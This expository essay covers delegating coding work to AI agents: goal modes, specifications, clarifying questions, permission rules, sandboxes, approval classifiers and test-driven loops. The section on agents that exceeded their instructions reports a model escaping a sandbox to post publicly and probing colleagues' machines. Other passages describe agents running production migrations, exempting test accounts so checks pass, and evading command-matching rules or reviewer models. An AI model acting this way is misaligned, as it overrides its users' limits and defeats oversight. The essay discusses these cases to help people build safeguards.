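An ordinary turn can end before the work is done, but in a goal mode the harness keeps starting new turns until a condition is met. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) describes the goal mode added to Codex as OpenAI's version of the "Ralph loop", the practice of restarting an agent on the same prompt until the job is finished.

OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* explains how the goal feature worked in mid-2026. The user types /goal followed by the outcome she wants. In one example, the outcome is a p95 latency below 120 milliseconds (the service answers 95% of its requests within that time) with the correctness tests still passing. Codex stores the goal with the conversation, not the project.

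When a turn ends, Codex can start another if the goal is still active and within budget, no other work is pending and the user hasn't sent a new message. It prompts the model to return to the goal and compare it with concrete evidence, such as changed files and test output, before declaring success. If the model uses no tools during one of these extra turns, Codex doesn't automatically start another, which prevents it from looping without doing anything.

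The loop ends when the model marks the goal complete, the user pauses or clears it, an obstacle requires the user's input, or the budget runs out. Running out of budget doesn't count as success. When that happens, the agent should stop its main work, summarize its progress and identify the next useful step. The model can start a goal or mark it complete, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear one.

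Claude Code has a command with the same name, but a different model decides when the work is done. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the user types /goal and a condition of up to 4,000 characters, and the agent starts at once with the condition as its instruction. After each turn, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a smaller, faster model, which returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. If the condition is not yet met, the agent gets the reason as guidance and starts another turn. If it is met, the goal ends. If the model judges the condition impossible, the goal also ends, and the harness records a failure.

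The user can clear the goal at any time. Claude Code clears it automatically if a turn fails because of something the user must fix, such as a failed login or an empty credit balance, but keeps it active through temporary problems such as an overloaded server. If the agent replies for several turns without using a tool, Claude Code returns control to the user with the goal still set. If a command is still running in the background when a turn ends, Claude Code postpones its check until a turn ends with nothing running.

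The smaller model can't run commands or open files, and evaluates the condition using only what appears in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises writing conditions that the agent's output can show have been met. "All tests in this folder pass" works because the agent runs the tests and the result appears in the conversation. The smaller model also evaluates a cap such as "stop after 20 turns" from the conversation, because the cap is part of the condition.

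In Codex, the model that did the work also decides whether it is complete. Claude Code has a smaller model decide, which guards against an agent stopping early because it considers its own work good enough. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives this problem as a reason to define success in advance. But the smaller model relies on what the agent chose to run and display. In the rate limit example, "impossible" might be the right verdict, since an old test contradicts the limit. If the agent has quietly exempted that test's account from the limit, however, the conversation will contain a clean test run and the verdict will probably be "met". Users who want a firmer check can have Claude Code run their own script after every turn.

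### Measurable and vague goals

A badly chosen condition does more harm in a goal mode, because the agent keeps working toward it. Osmani's example is getting a web page's time to interactive, the wait before it responds to the user, below one second. Suppose the page takes 2.4 seconds. The agent makes a change, measures 1.6 seconds and continues, then makes another change, measures 0.9 seconds and stops.

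Osmani advises against broad goals such as improving the user experience. An agent could rearrange the menus, add animations or rewrite the help text, but it would have no way to measure which changes helped or to know when to stop. A model asked to check whether the goal had been met would still return a verdict, but another model might return a different one. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani quotes a more usable goal for a home page, which is to score at least 90 on Lighthouse, a tool that grades web pages, and to stop after five tries.

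A numeric goal also needs constraints and a fixed way of measuring. Otherwise, an agent asked to make a page load in under a second could do it by deleting the pictures, or by measuring the load time on a fast computer next to the server. In OpenAI's latency example, the agent must get latency below 120 milliseconds and pass the correctness tests, so an improvement from 180 to 135 doesn't complete the goal. If the measurement won't run, the agent has to report that.

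OpenAI recommends six parts for a goal: the outcome, how to verify it, what must not get worse, what the agent may use, how it should choose its next attempt, and when it should give up and report. Osmani's list has most of these parts but no rule for choosing the next attempt. In the latency example, the agent records after each attempt what it changed, the measured result, and which experiment looks best next.

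Goals can also be too narrow. "Fix the failing checkout test" points the agent to one test, when the fault may lie in other software that the checkout depends on. OpenAI prefers a goal of making all the checkout tests pass without changing how the service behaves toward other programs.

When nobody can say in advance how much of a task is achievable, the goal can be a report of what was and wasn't achieved. OpenAI describes using Codex to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper that trains neural networks to offset trading risk. The paper doesn't provide its random seeds or trained networks, so an exact reproduction was impossible. The goal was a report that separated reproduced results, approximate results, blocked results and remaining uncertainty. Codex reproduced a reference price, trained new networks and rebuilt the main charts, which amounted to a partial and approximate reproduction.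 This is OpenAI's account of its own product. The same approach would suit debugging when the cause may never be found.

Choosing the measure also means deciding what matters. Someone who wants a better user experience has to find out whether visitors leave because the page is slow or because they can't find the search box. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* suggests discussing the work with Codex first and then asking it to set the goal. This saves typing, but a user who accepts an agent's proposed speed target without thinking may get a fast page that people still can't navigate.

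### Specification-driven development

A goal in Codex or Claude Code belongs to one conversation, so colleagues and later agents may never see it. Specification-driven development describes the intended behavior in files that agents read before writing code. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to add photo sharing to an app. The agent has to guess which formats to accept, how large a photo can be and who may delete it. A specification would settle this in a few sentences, for example by allowing JPEG or PNG files of up to 10 megabytes that only the uploader can delete.

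Piskala distinguishes three degrees of rigor. In spec-first development, a team writes the specification before the code but may neglect it afterwards. If the developer later raised her rate limit to 200, the specification might still have the old figure. In spec-anchored development, the team updates the specification whenever the behavior changes, and tests based on it fail if the code doesn't match. In spec-as-source development, people edit only the specification and a program generates all the code. To raise the limit, she would change the number in the specification and regenerate the code.

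Piskala considers the anchored approach best for most production software. Spec-as-source is already normal in parts of the car industry, where engineers design control systems in the modeling tool Simulink and generate C code that nobody edits by hand. Piskala argues that regenerating the code keeps it in line with the specification automatically. That is reasonable for a conventional generator that applies fixed rules, but doubtful for a language model, which can produce different code from the same specification, as Piskala acknowledges elsewhere in the guide.

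Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, studied how people use this approach. They collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories, and 92% of the files date from 2026. One app-generating service created 13,749 of the repositories, so the repository count overstates how many teams have chosen to work this way. The researchers closely analyzed 266 repositories that had some popularity and sustained work on specifications. They also analyzed 99 Reddit posts and comments and interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development.

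Most of the toolmakers wanted a specification to describe what the software does and leave out how it does it, but most users included both. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 documents from the selected repositories, and estimated that 77.6% of the specifications contain implementation detail. Of those, 75% name things like functions, file paths or library versions, which can change when someone reorganizes the code without changing what the software does. Interviewees added such detail where they thought the agent was weak, or where it couldn't know something, such as an internal system's error codes.

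An estimated 82% of specifications describe new features, and practitioners commonly skipped them for small tasks and bug fixes. One interviewee had no time for the specification process when a live system needed an urgent repair.

In the sample, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit. This looks more like spec-first than spec-anchored development, but the count leaves out commits made before a file was moved, and OpenSpec, the tool behind 78% of the sample, moves every completed change into an archive. The interviews are a better guide to whether people maintain their specifications. Some users kept them current, some accumulated a record of past changes, and a few threw them away once the code existed.

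Agents drafted most of the specifications, and most tool users read them only partially or had other agents review them. This weakens the case for the method, because a person is supposed to use the specification to decide what the software should do. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in all three.

Most interviewees thought agents worked more reliably with specifications, but they couldn't separate this from the improvement in models over the same period. One team compared working from specifications with direct prompting and reported on Reddit that specifications used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. The team couldn't prove that the code was better. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may come from developers working out what they want before they delegate. They propose comparing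 three groups: one whose agent receives the specification, one that writes a specification but withholds it from the agent, and one that writes none. If they are right, the first two groups should do about equally well.

Code can disagree with its specification because the agent did not follow the specification or because the specification is out of date. For example, if the specification sets a limit of 100 and the code uses 200, the agent may have made a mistake, or a colleague may have raised the limit on purpose and forgotten to update the specification. An automatic check can find the mismatch in either case, but a person has to decide whether to correct the code or the specification.

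Teams put instructions that apply to every job in a project in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, so that they don't have to repeat them in each specification. The harness gives this file to the model at the start of a session. The developer's file might contain the command that runs the tests and a rule that the code records all prices in cents. When their agents strayed from specifications, Reddit posters added conventions they hadn't stated to such files. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the files for stable team knowledge, but leave open whether specifications replace, complement or duplicate them. Their evidence comes from practitioners' accounts, so it doesn't establish how reliably agents follow the files.

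### Whether agents notice what is missing

Even a careful description has gaps. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of the questions agents ask, creates gaps in short programming problems by removing the goal, removing a constraint or replacing exact terms with vague ones. The rate-limit request could become, respectively, "count each account's requests", "limit each account to 100 requests" with no time period, or "keep heavy users under control". *Asking What Matters* (2026) considers which missing facts are worth asking about and whether the user can supply them. The developer knows who her clients are, but she may not know what should happen when two servers have different counts.

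*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents ask for missing details. A language model shortened 500 real GitHub issues, removing details such as error messages and code snippets. Agents worked with the full issue, with the short version and nobody to ask, or with the short version and a simulated user who had the full text.

The agents mostly didn't ask questions unless the prompt told them to. Even when encouraged to ask, most of the six models had trouble telling incomplete issues from complete ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this well, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. When the prompt required questions, every model solved more issues than it had with the shortened issues alone, by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full issues, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

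These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may ask clarifying questions more readily. The incomplete issues people usually write tend to include more technical detail than the short ones used here, so asking might help less with ordinary requests. But some models may have seen the original projects in training and recalled the missing details, which would make missing information look less harmful than it is.

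Newer models still do far worse when nobody answers their questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on freelance jobs on Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request for new software and questioned a simulated client who had the full requirements. It then built the software without further help and succeeded only if every test passed. The researchers also tested two models with no questions allowed and, separately, with all the requirements provided from the start.

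| Model | No answers | Answers to its questions | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Part of the first jump probably comes from details such as how to start the program and how to format its output. The tests depend on these details, so an agent that had to guess them could build something sensible and still fail. The next jump is harder to explain this way, because the agents could have asked the client for whatever they needed. Even with full requirements, both models failed at least a quarter of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models in the main comparison, succeeded on 67% of tasks after asking the client questions.

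Li, Wang and colleagues separately tested whether the agents had understood the requirements. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its code met that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34% to 68% when the explanation was wrong. Agents wrongly explained 3% to 6% of the requirements even when the client had fully disclosed them. Having the agent explain the task back before it starts would therefore be an easy way to catch some mistakes.

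The experiment instructed agents to ask questions, so it doesn't show whether they would have asked unprompted. A developer who wants questions should request them explicitly before leaving the agent to work overnight. In the original Upwork conversations where requirements emerged after the first request, an average of 69% of those requirements emerged in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, when an agent working alone might already have built on a wrong guess.

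### Is a complete specification as hard to write as the program?

A specification with no gaps would be one way to avoid wrong guesses, but a common objection is that it would be as hard to write as the program itself. A program determines what happens for every possible input, so the specification would have to cover a great many cases, such as a request that arrives during a restart or an account that someone deletes halfway through a minute. Its wording would have to be so exact that it amounted to code, and its author couldn't run it to find the mistakes.

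Agarwal and colleagues' findings give this objection some support. They report that in existing systems a specification can become larger than the code. Their interviewees also kept refining what they wanted as they built, so many of them couldn't have written a complete specification at the start.

A specification only has to cover what its author cares about, so two programs can differ throughout and both satisfy it. Li, Wang and colleagues verified this for their 100 tasks by making a reference version of each program and an alternative version with equivalent behavior, and checking that both passed all the tests. Their requirements fixed how to start the software, what it accepts and what it returns, and left its internal design to the agent. Piskala similarly advises adding detail to a requirement only until it has one reasonable interpretation.

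I find this reply convincing for choices that nobody outside the program could notice, but people can't always identify those choices in advance. For example, several choices about the rate limit look internal, but people outside the program could notice them.

The developer's description defines a client as a user account and applies the limit to any 60 seconds. Without the words "any 60 seconds", the agent might have reset the count at the start of each clock minute. An account could then send 100 requests in the last second of one minute and another 100 in the first second of the next, the kind of burst she wanted to prevent.

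The agent can choose which files to change and what to call the new functions. It can store the time of each recent request or use a more compact record, as long as the limit stays exact. It can also choose the wording of the error message, as long as the message explains the limit. The developer may prefer some of these choices when she reviews the code, but her clients would hardly notice the difference.

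The description doesn't mention other choices that would affect her clients. If the service runs on three machines and each keeps its own count, an account could make 300 requests a minute, and a test on a single machine would still pass. If refused requests count toward the limit, a client program that keeps retrying may stay blocked indefinitely. If a restart erases the counts, an account that has just reached its limit can immediately send 100 more requests.

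She could add a line for each of these, but she would probably miss others. Instead, she could ask the agent to list every choice a client might notice before it writes any code. Given the *Ambig-SWE* results, the list will probably be incomplete, so she should compare it with what she knows about the service, starting with the fact that it runs on three machines.

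## How constraints are set and enforced

For the rate limit to hold across three machines, they have to share a count. The obvious place to keep it is the database they all use, which would need a new table. Adding one is a migration, a change to the database's structure. A faulty migration on the production database, which holds the customers' live data, can stop the service or destroy data, so the developer forbids the agent to run one there. The agent may write the migration and test it on a copy, but she will apply it to the production database herself.

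A user can state a constraint in the task description, or set up the harness, the software that runs the model, so that the agent has no way to violate it. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the harness enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt or a CLAUDE.md file influence what the model attempts but don't change what the harness allows.

### Limits written as instructions

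An instruction such as "Don't change the production database" takes seconds to write, and it rules out the usual migration command, a script that does the same thing, and a request to another program that has access to the database. Instructions can also set limits that software can't easily check, such as not doing anything customers would notice.

But the agent has to interpret the instruction. If the database is named "main" in the project's settings and nothing indicates that customers depend on it, an agent could run the migration there by mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes such honest mistakes from overeager behavior, in which the agent understands the goal but takes a step its user wouldn't have approved. The company's log of internal incidents includes an agent's attempt to run migrations on a production database, which Anthropic attributes to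 overeagerness.

A written limit can conflict with other text the agent reads. For example, the project's contributor guide might tell everyone to run new migrations immediately, and the agent would have to work out which instruction takes priority. On a long run, the limit may also drop out of the model's context when the harness condenses older messages.

### Limits that software enforces

In Claude Code, the developer can write rules that allow an action, require her approval for it or deny it, and a denial overrides the other two. Rules about shell commands only match the text of the command, however. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule against commands that begin with "git push" misses the same command with an option inserted after "git". A rule against her migration command would also miss a short Python program that connects to the database and adds the table. Anthropic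 therefore doesn't regard these rules as a security boundary, and recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold. According to an IT guide from the University of Vermont, Claude Code's file tools and the programs it starts can reach the same files through different layers, so a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other.

A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict what the agent's programs can reach, however the agent words its commands. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. By default, Codex can write only within its workspace and has no network access, so neither the usual command nor a program the agent writes itself can connect to a production database on another machine. The cloud version of Codex also removes passwords and other secrets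 stored for the project before the agent starts work.

Sandboxing makes agents less convenient to use. An agent without network access can't download a package it needs, and Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI has a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

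Software can also enforce a spending cap, such as the budget in Codex's goal mode. The cap prevents an agent from working all night on a hopeless problem, but it would do little to protect the database, because a migration can take one command and cost almost nothing.

Even a perfect sandbox doesn't prevent the agent from changing the production database indirectly. The agent is supposed to include the migration in its pull request. If the company's systems automatically run new migrations after every merge, the database will change when the developer merges the request. To prevent this, she has to notice the problem in her review or add a separate approval before deployment.

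### Approving each action

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness pauses before most edits, commands and network requests and shows the user what the agent is about to do. If the agent tries to run the migration, the developer can refuse and add a comment explaining why. She can also catch actions she never thought to forbid. But she has to be at her desk, so an overnight run would stop at the first approval request.

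She also has to read the prompts. Most are for harmless actions such as running the tests, and after dozens of these, people tend to approve without looking, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those actions probably deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

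Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. However, the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and developers protecting their own customers' data might refuse more often. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change.

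Fatigue also leads people to loosen their settings. Osmani uses the term "permission laundering" for when people tired of prompts give agents much broader access than the agents need. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. With that setting, the Python program that adds the table could run without a prompt.

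### A second model as the approver

Anthropic and OpenAI now let users have a second model answer permission prompts. Anthropic's version, auto mode, is the default for most new Claude Code sessions. It applies the user's permission rules first. It then allows most file reads and edits within the project without review, and a separate classifier model reviews most other actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision.

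According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks production migrations by default. The developer can permit one by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. The classifier also treats a remark such as "wait until I review before deploying" as a reason to block, and the agent can't lift that limit by deciding that the condition has been met. But the classifier rereads the conversation for each check, so the limit can stop applying if the harness has condensed the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for limits that must always hold.

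In Codex, the second model reviews only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, such as leaving the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same. If the reviewer denies an action, the agent must find a safer way or stop and ask. Trębacz and colleagues used a separate agent to review actions because the main one is under pressure to finish the task and may treat the need for approval as an obstacle.

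In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and would have allowed only 6 that testers stopped. An earlier version did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which agents had gone beyond what Anthropic's staff wanted, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

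In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. If the developer had written "get the shared count working on the live service", the classifier might have taken this as permission for the migration. OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behavior, but the two companies used different cases, so their figures don't show which product is safer.

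Both systems are less predictable than a deny rule, which treats the same command the same way every time, because a model's verdict can depend on how it interprets the conversation. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide guarantees. Anthropic concedes that someone who already reviews every action carefully may be worse off with the classifier, and it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, which is a drawback when the request is vague.

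Jha and colleagues found the same weakness in most proposed defenses for coding agents, which rely on a model's judgment. They list enforceable limits on an agent's authority as an open problem.

### A process the agent cannot skip

A team can also enforce the order in which work happens, and *Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) describes a framework for doing so. Hartman, who works at the software company Databricks, divides such frameworks by how they get an agent to follow good practice. Some rely on persuasion through written rules, which the model may ignore. Others have the agent prepare a careful specification and plan, then rely on it to follow them. Consort uses controls that the agent can't edit.

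In Consort, a fixed program controls the sequence of stages instead of a model, so the agents can't get it to skip one. During the design stage, agents with separate roles write a specification and a list of tests, which the program freezes once a person approves them. For each piece of work in the build stage, the program creates a branch of the real database, a disposable copy that shares the original's storage until something in it changes. One agent is responsible for the tests and another for the code. The program counts the work as passing only when the tests succeed on a branch, regardless of what either agent reports. A person has to approve the finished work before the program deploys it.

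The agent working on the rate limit would run its migration on a branch. If the migration deleted a column by mistake, the production database would be unaffected and the program would discard the branch. The migration would reach production only through the deployment step, after a person had approved it.

This setup requires a database that can branch with little overhead, and much more infrastructure than a written rule. Hartman considers it excessive for a throwaway prototype and acknowledges that competing frameworks work with more agents and models. Approval fatigue could also return, because a person has to approve every major decision. But these decisions are far rarer than commands, and people may take them more seriously. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

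Hartman compared the features of Consort with those of four other frameworks, without running them on the same tasks. The comparison shows which steps each framework makes compulsory, but not whether Consort produces better software. Hartman hypothesizes that, given the same model and the same feature to build, Consort's output should have fewer unnoticed regressions and be easier to maintain. The experiment to test this hasn't taken place. Hartman wants people who didn't build any of the frameworks to run it, and has committed in advance to what they should measure.

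### Agents that exceeded their instructions

An internal OpenAI model bypassed both written and enforced limits in an incident that the company disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the model was designed to work alone for very long periods. During a test on a public benchmark, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's own instructions asked participants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, got around the sandbox's restrictions and opened a public pull request. OpenAI quickly closed it, but other participants had already seen the method and went on to use it.

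The model kept trying until it found a weakness in the sandbox, whereas earlier models had given up on the pull request. The persistence that makes an agent useful overnight made this failure possible. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. It warns that checking actions one at a time can miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but lead to a result nobody would approve.

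OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to retain instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. It then restored limited access and reported no serious breaches over the next several weeks, but that is a short period, and OpenAI's is the only account of it.

Before restoring access, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one of those, the model found that a resource was missing and began logging in to other machines without good reason. It also tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees.

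An agent with a goal but no stated limits has to infer them. For example, the goal "Make one rate limit hold across all three machines" doesn't mention the production database, and in many projects running a migration is an ordinary part of such a job. An agent that gives up easily might stop when it finds that a table it needs doesn't exist. A more persistent one will look for another way, and as it runs out of ordinary options, it becomes more likely to do something the developer would object to but never prohibited.

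She should therefore state the limit even if software also enforces it, so that the agent can plan around it instead of treating a blocked connection as a fault to fix. She should also give the agent a test database and keep the production password off its machine, so that the agent won't have it even if the sandbox fails.

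## How test-driven delegation works

In test-driven delegation, the developer gives the agent tests that fail at first and asks it to change the code until they pass. She has already told the agent what she wants and what it must leave alone, and the tests add a success criterion that it can check while she sleeps. The agent can run them as often as needed, and each failure comes with a message about what the service did instead of what the test expected.

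Test-driven delegation grew out of test-driven development, which programmers practiced long before agents. The programmer writes a small test for behavior that doesn't exist yet and runs it to confirm that it fails, because a test that passes before the feature exists can't show that the feature works. She then writes just enough code to make the test pass. Finally she cleans up the code, for example by merging two functions that do nearly the same thing, and reruns the tests in case the cleanup broke something.

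Studies of human teams suggest that test-driven development improves software but takes longer. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of four teams at IBM and Microsoft, in which defect density fell by up to 90% and development time rose by up to 35%. In another study, 24 professional engineers worked in two groups, and the test-driven group's code scored 18% higher on functional tests but took 16% longer to write. Han and colleagues hope to avoid the extra time by having agents write the code that passes people's tests, but they attribute that time mainly to writing the tests, which a person would still do under their plan.

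Delegating the code also changes what the tests are for. A programmer who writes both the test and the code remembers what she intended, so she can fix a test that turns out not to check it. An agent has only the tests and perhaps a few sentences of description, so a gap in the tests can easily become a gap in the software. The person delegating may also never read the code closely, so most of what she knows about it comes from the tests. If she wants the agent to work while she sleeps, she has to write all the tests beforehand instead of adding one at a time as she learns.

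### Three tests for the rate limit

Suppose the developer writes these tests in Python, using a helper called `send` that sends a given number of requests from one account at a given second and returns a list of the replies.

```python
def test_limit():
    replies = send("ann", 101, at=0)
    assert replies[99] == OK
    assert replies[100] == REFUSED

def test_other_accounts():
    send("ann", 101, at=0)
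    assert send("bob", 1, at=0) == [OK]

def test_any_60_seconds():
    send("ann", 100, at=59)
    assert send("ann", 1, at=61) == [REFUSED]
```

The limit test sends 101 requests from Ann's account and checks that the service accepts the 100th and refuses the 101st. (Python counts from 0, so the 100th reply has index 99.) The other-accounts test checks that Ann's requests don't lock out Bob. The 60-second test sends 100 requests just before a clock minute ends and one more just after, then checks that the service refuses the last one, because the limit applies to any 60-second period.

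The agent starts by running all the tests. The limit test and the 60-second test fail, with messages showing a normal reply instead of the expected refusal. The other-accounts test passes because a service without a limit refuses nobody. Passing means nothing yet, but this test will fail later if the new limit lumps all the accounts together.

The agent reads the messages, finds the code that receives requests, and adds a counter that counts requests and resets every minute. When it reruns the tests, the limit test passes, but the other-accounts test now fails because Ann's requests have also used up Bob's allowance. The 60-second test still fails because the counter reset at second 60. The agent fixes both faults by storing the times of each account's recent requests and counting only those from the past 60 seconds. Now all three tests pass.

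Next, the agent runs the whole test suite to look for regressions. The old test that sends 150 requests from one account fails, as it must if the limit works, and the agent stops as instructed. In the morning, she changes the test to spread its requests over two accounts. The agent reruns the suite, which passes, then tidies its code, runs the suite a final time and opens the pull request.

These tests run on one machine. To check the count that the service's three machines share, she needs another test that sends one account's requests to more than one of them.

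### How TDFlow turns failing tests into a patch

A single agent did all the work in this example. Han and colleagues built TDFlow, a system that divides the loop among sub-agents, each a language model with its own instructions and a few tools. A fixed program decides which sub-agent runs next.

TDFlow starts with a description of the issue and two sets of tests. The reproduction tests fail now and should pass once the issue is fixed. The regression tests pass now and must keep passing. It then works as follows:

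1. The program runs the reproduction tests and collects their error messages.

2. A proposing sub-agent reads the description, the failing tests and the errors, looks through the repository, and writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. It can view and search files, but it can't edit them or run commands.

3. If the patch doesn't fit the files, for example because it misquotes a line it is meant to replace, a revising sub-agent corrects the quoted lines without touching the new code.

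4. The program applies the patch and runs all the tests. If they pass, it stops.

5. For each failing test, a debugging sub-agent steps through the code with a debugger, a tool that pauses a program so its user can inspect it, and writes a report on the cause.

6. The proposing sub-agent receives every earlier patch, the tests each one failed and the reports, and writes a new patch.

Each new patch applies to the original code, so a bad early edit doesn't linger in the files. By default the loop runs at most ten times. If no patch has passed every test by then, TDFlow selects one by the rule

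choose the patch i with the largest R(i), among those with B(i) = 0

where R(i) is the number of reproduction tests that patch i passes and B(i) is the number of regression tests it breaks. A patch that solves most of the problem and breaks nothing therefore beats one that solves all of it and breaks something.

If the developer hadn't fixed the old test, every correct rate-limit patch would break it, so this rule would reject them all and favor a patch that exempts the test's account from the limit. TDFlow can't change a test, and it has no way to stop early when two tests contradict each other. SWE-bench avoids this problem because its regression tests should still pass after the real fix.

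Han and colleagues compared TDFlow with four other systems on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues. Every system had the human-written tests and used GPT-4.1.

| System | Issues resolved | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|
| TDFlow | 88.8% | $1.51 |
| Agentless | 61.0% | $0.53 |
| SWE-Agent | 49.0% | $0.89 |
| ExpeRepair | 48.6% | $0.84 |
| OpenHands | 47.8% | $1.32 |

The systems used the same model, so the large gap must come from how they organize the work. However, the percentages cover somewhat different sets of issues. TDFlow's score excludes 22 of the 300 issues because it couldn't run them. Counting those as failures would lower its score to about 82%, still well ahead of Agentless. OpenHands's score also excludes about 90 issues on which it broke down.

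On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people have checked for solvability, TDFlow ran on GPT-5. With human-written tests, it resolved 94.3% of the issues it could run, at about a dollar each. Without the debugging sub-agents, it resolved 87.2%. When another sub-agent, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, had to write the tests from the issue description, the success rate fell to 68.0% and the cost rose to $4.12. (The paper's introduction gives 69.8% instead.)

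Many of the generated tests were invalid. A valid test fails on the original code and passes on the project's real fix. When all the generated tests for an issue were valid, TDFlow resolved 93.3% of the issues, almost the same rate as with human-written tests. Han and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is now writing the right tests, rather than writing code that passes them. That is plausible, but a model probably writes valid tests most often for the clearest issues, which would be easier to fix anyway.

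The scores of 88.8% and 94.3% measure something different from ordinary SWE-bench scores because the systems received the grading tests at the start, which the benchmark normally withholds. If a test requires an error message with exact wording that the issue never mentions, an agent with the test could copy the wording, while an agent working only from the issue could write a sensible fix and fail.

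The comparison between systems is still fair because they all saw the tests. But the scores measure how often TDFlow can pass tests it has seen, not how often it does what the person who reported the issue wanted. The 68.0% score is a closer measure of that, because in those runs TDFlow saw only its own tests. Han and colleagues also call TDFlow's ability to pass tests human-level, although they didn't have people attempt the same issues. They did have programmers inspect the patches for test exploitation, and they counted the seven cases found as failures.

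### Who writes the tests

The developer wrote her own tests, and they checked the limit over any 60 seconds, as she intended. Suppose she had instead asked the agent to write them from the sentence "limit each client to 100 requests a minute". The agent might take "a minute" to mean a clock minute. It would then write a test that expects Ann to be allowed 100 requests at second 59 and another 100 at second 61, write code that allows this, and report that every test passes.

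When an agent misreads a request and writes both the code and its test from that misreading, the test repeats the code's mistake and so can't reveal it. This is called circular validation. Writing the test first doesn't help, because both still come from the same misreading.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *TDD-Agent* that an agent that writes its own tests fails mostly in this way. Their agent had to fill in 455 missing functions from eight Python projects. For each one, it wrote tests and then the function, ran the tests, and could revise the function, the tests or both for up to ten rounds. The projects' own tests, which the agent never saw, decided whether the function was correct.

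Most of the functions that failed the projects' tests had passed the agent's own tests. Some of the agent's tests were wrong and would have rejected a correct function. Others were right but too weak to catch faulty functions.

The method still produced better code than an ordinary coding agent. With GPT-5-mini, it got 78.2% of the functions right, compared with 61.3% for the widely used mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V3.2 the scores were 90.8% and 84.2%, and with a small Qwen model they were 59.3% and 53.0%. Most of the improvement came in the first six or seven rounds, so a cap on the number of rounds needn't reduce accuracy much.

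Revising the tests seems to have been an important part of this. Yu and colleagues tried four reduced versions of the method, including one that froze the tests after the agent wrote them, and none scored above 72.1% with GPT-5-mini. The agent's tests also generally improved from round to round. The researchers measured this with mutation testing, which introduces small deliberate errors into a correct function and counts how many the tests catch.

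An agent that can change both the code and the tests might break a correct function to satisfy a bad test, or delete a good test to keep a bad function. This happened in only 3% to 8% of the failures, depending on the model. Misunderstanding the task was a much bigger problem.

TDFlow, by contrast, never lets its sub-agents change a test once the work has begun. This is the safer rule for tests supplied by a person, because they record what she wants. If an agent thinks one is wrong, it should ask her. There is little reason to protect an agent's own tests, since they are only its guess at what she wants.

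Another option is to have separate agents write the tests and do the work. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, Rehan (2026) uses this arrangement to produce instructions for other agents, such as a customer support agent that must verify a person's identity before it cancels an order. One agent turns a specification into tests and must be able to cite the clause that supports each expected result. A second agent sees only some of the tests and revises the support agent's instructions until the support agent passes those. The hidden tests check how well the instructions work on other cases.

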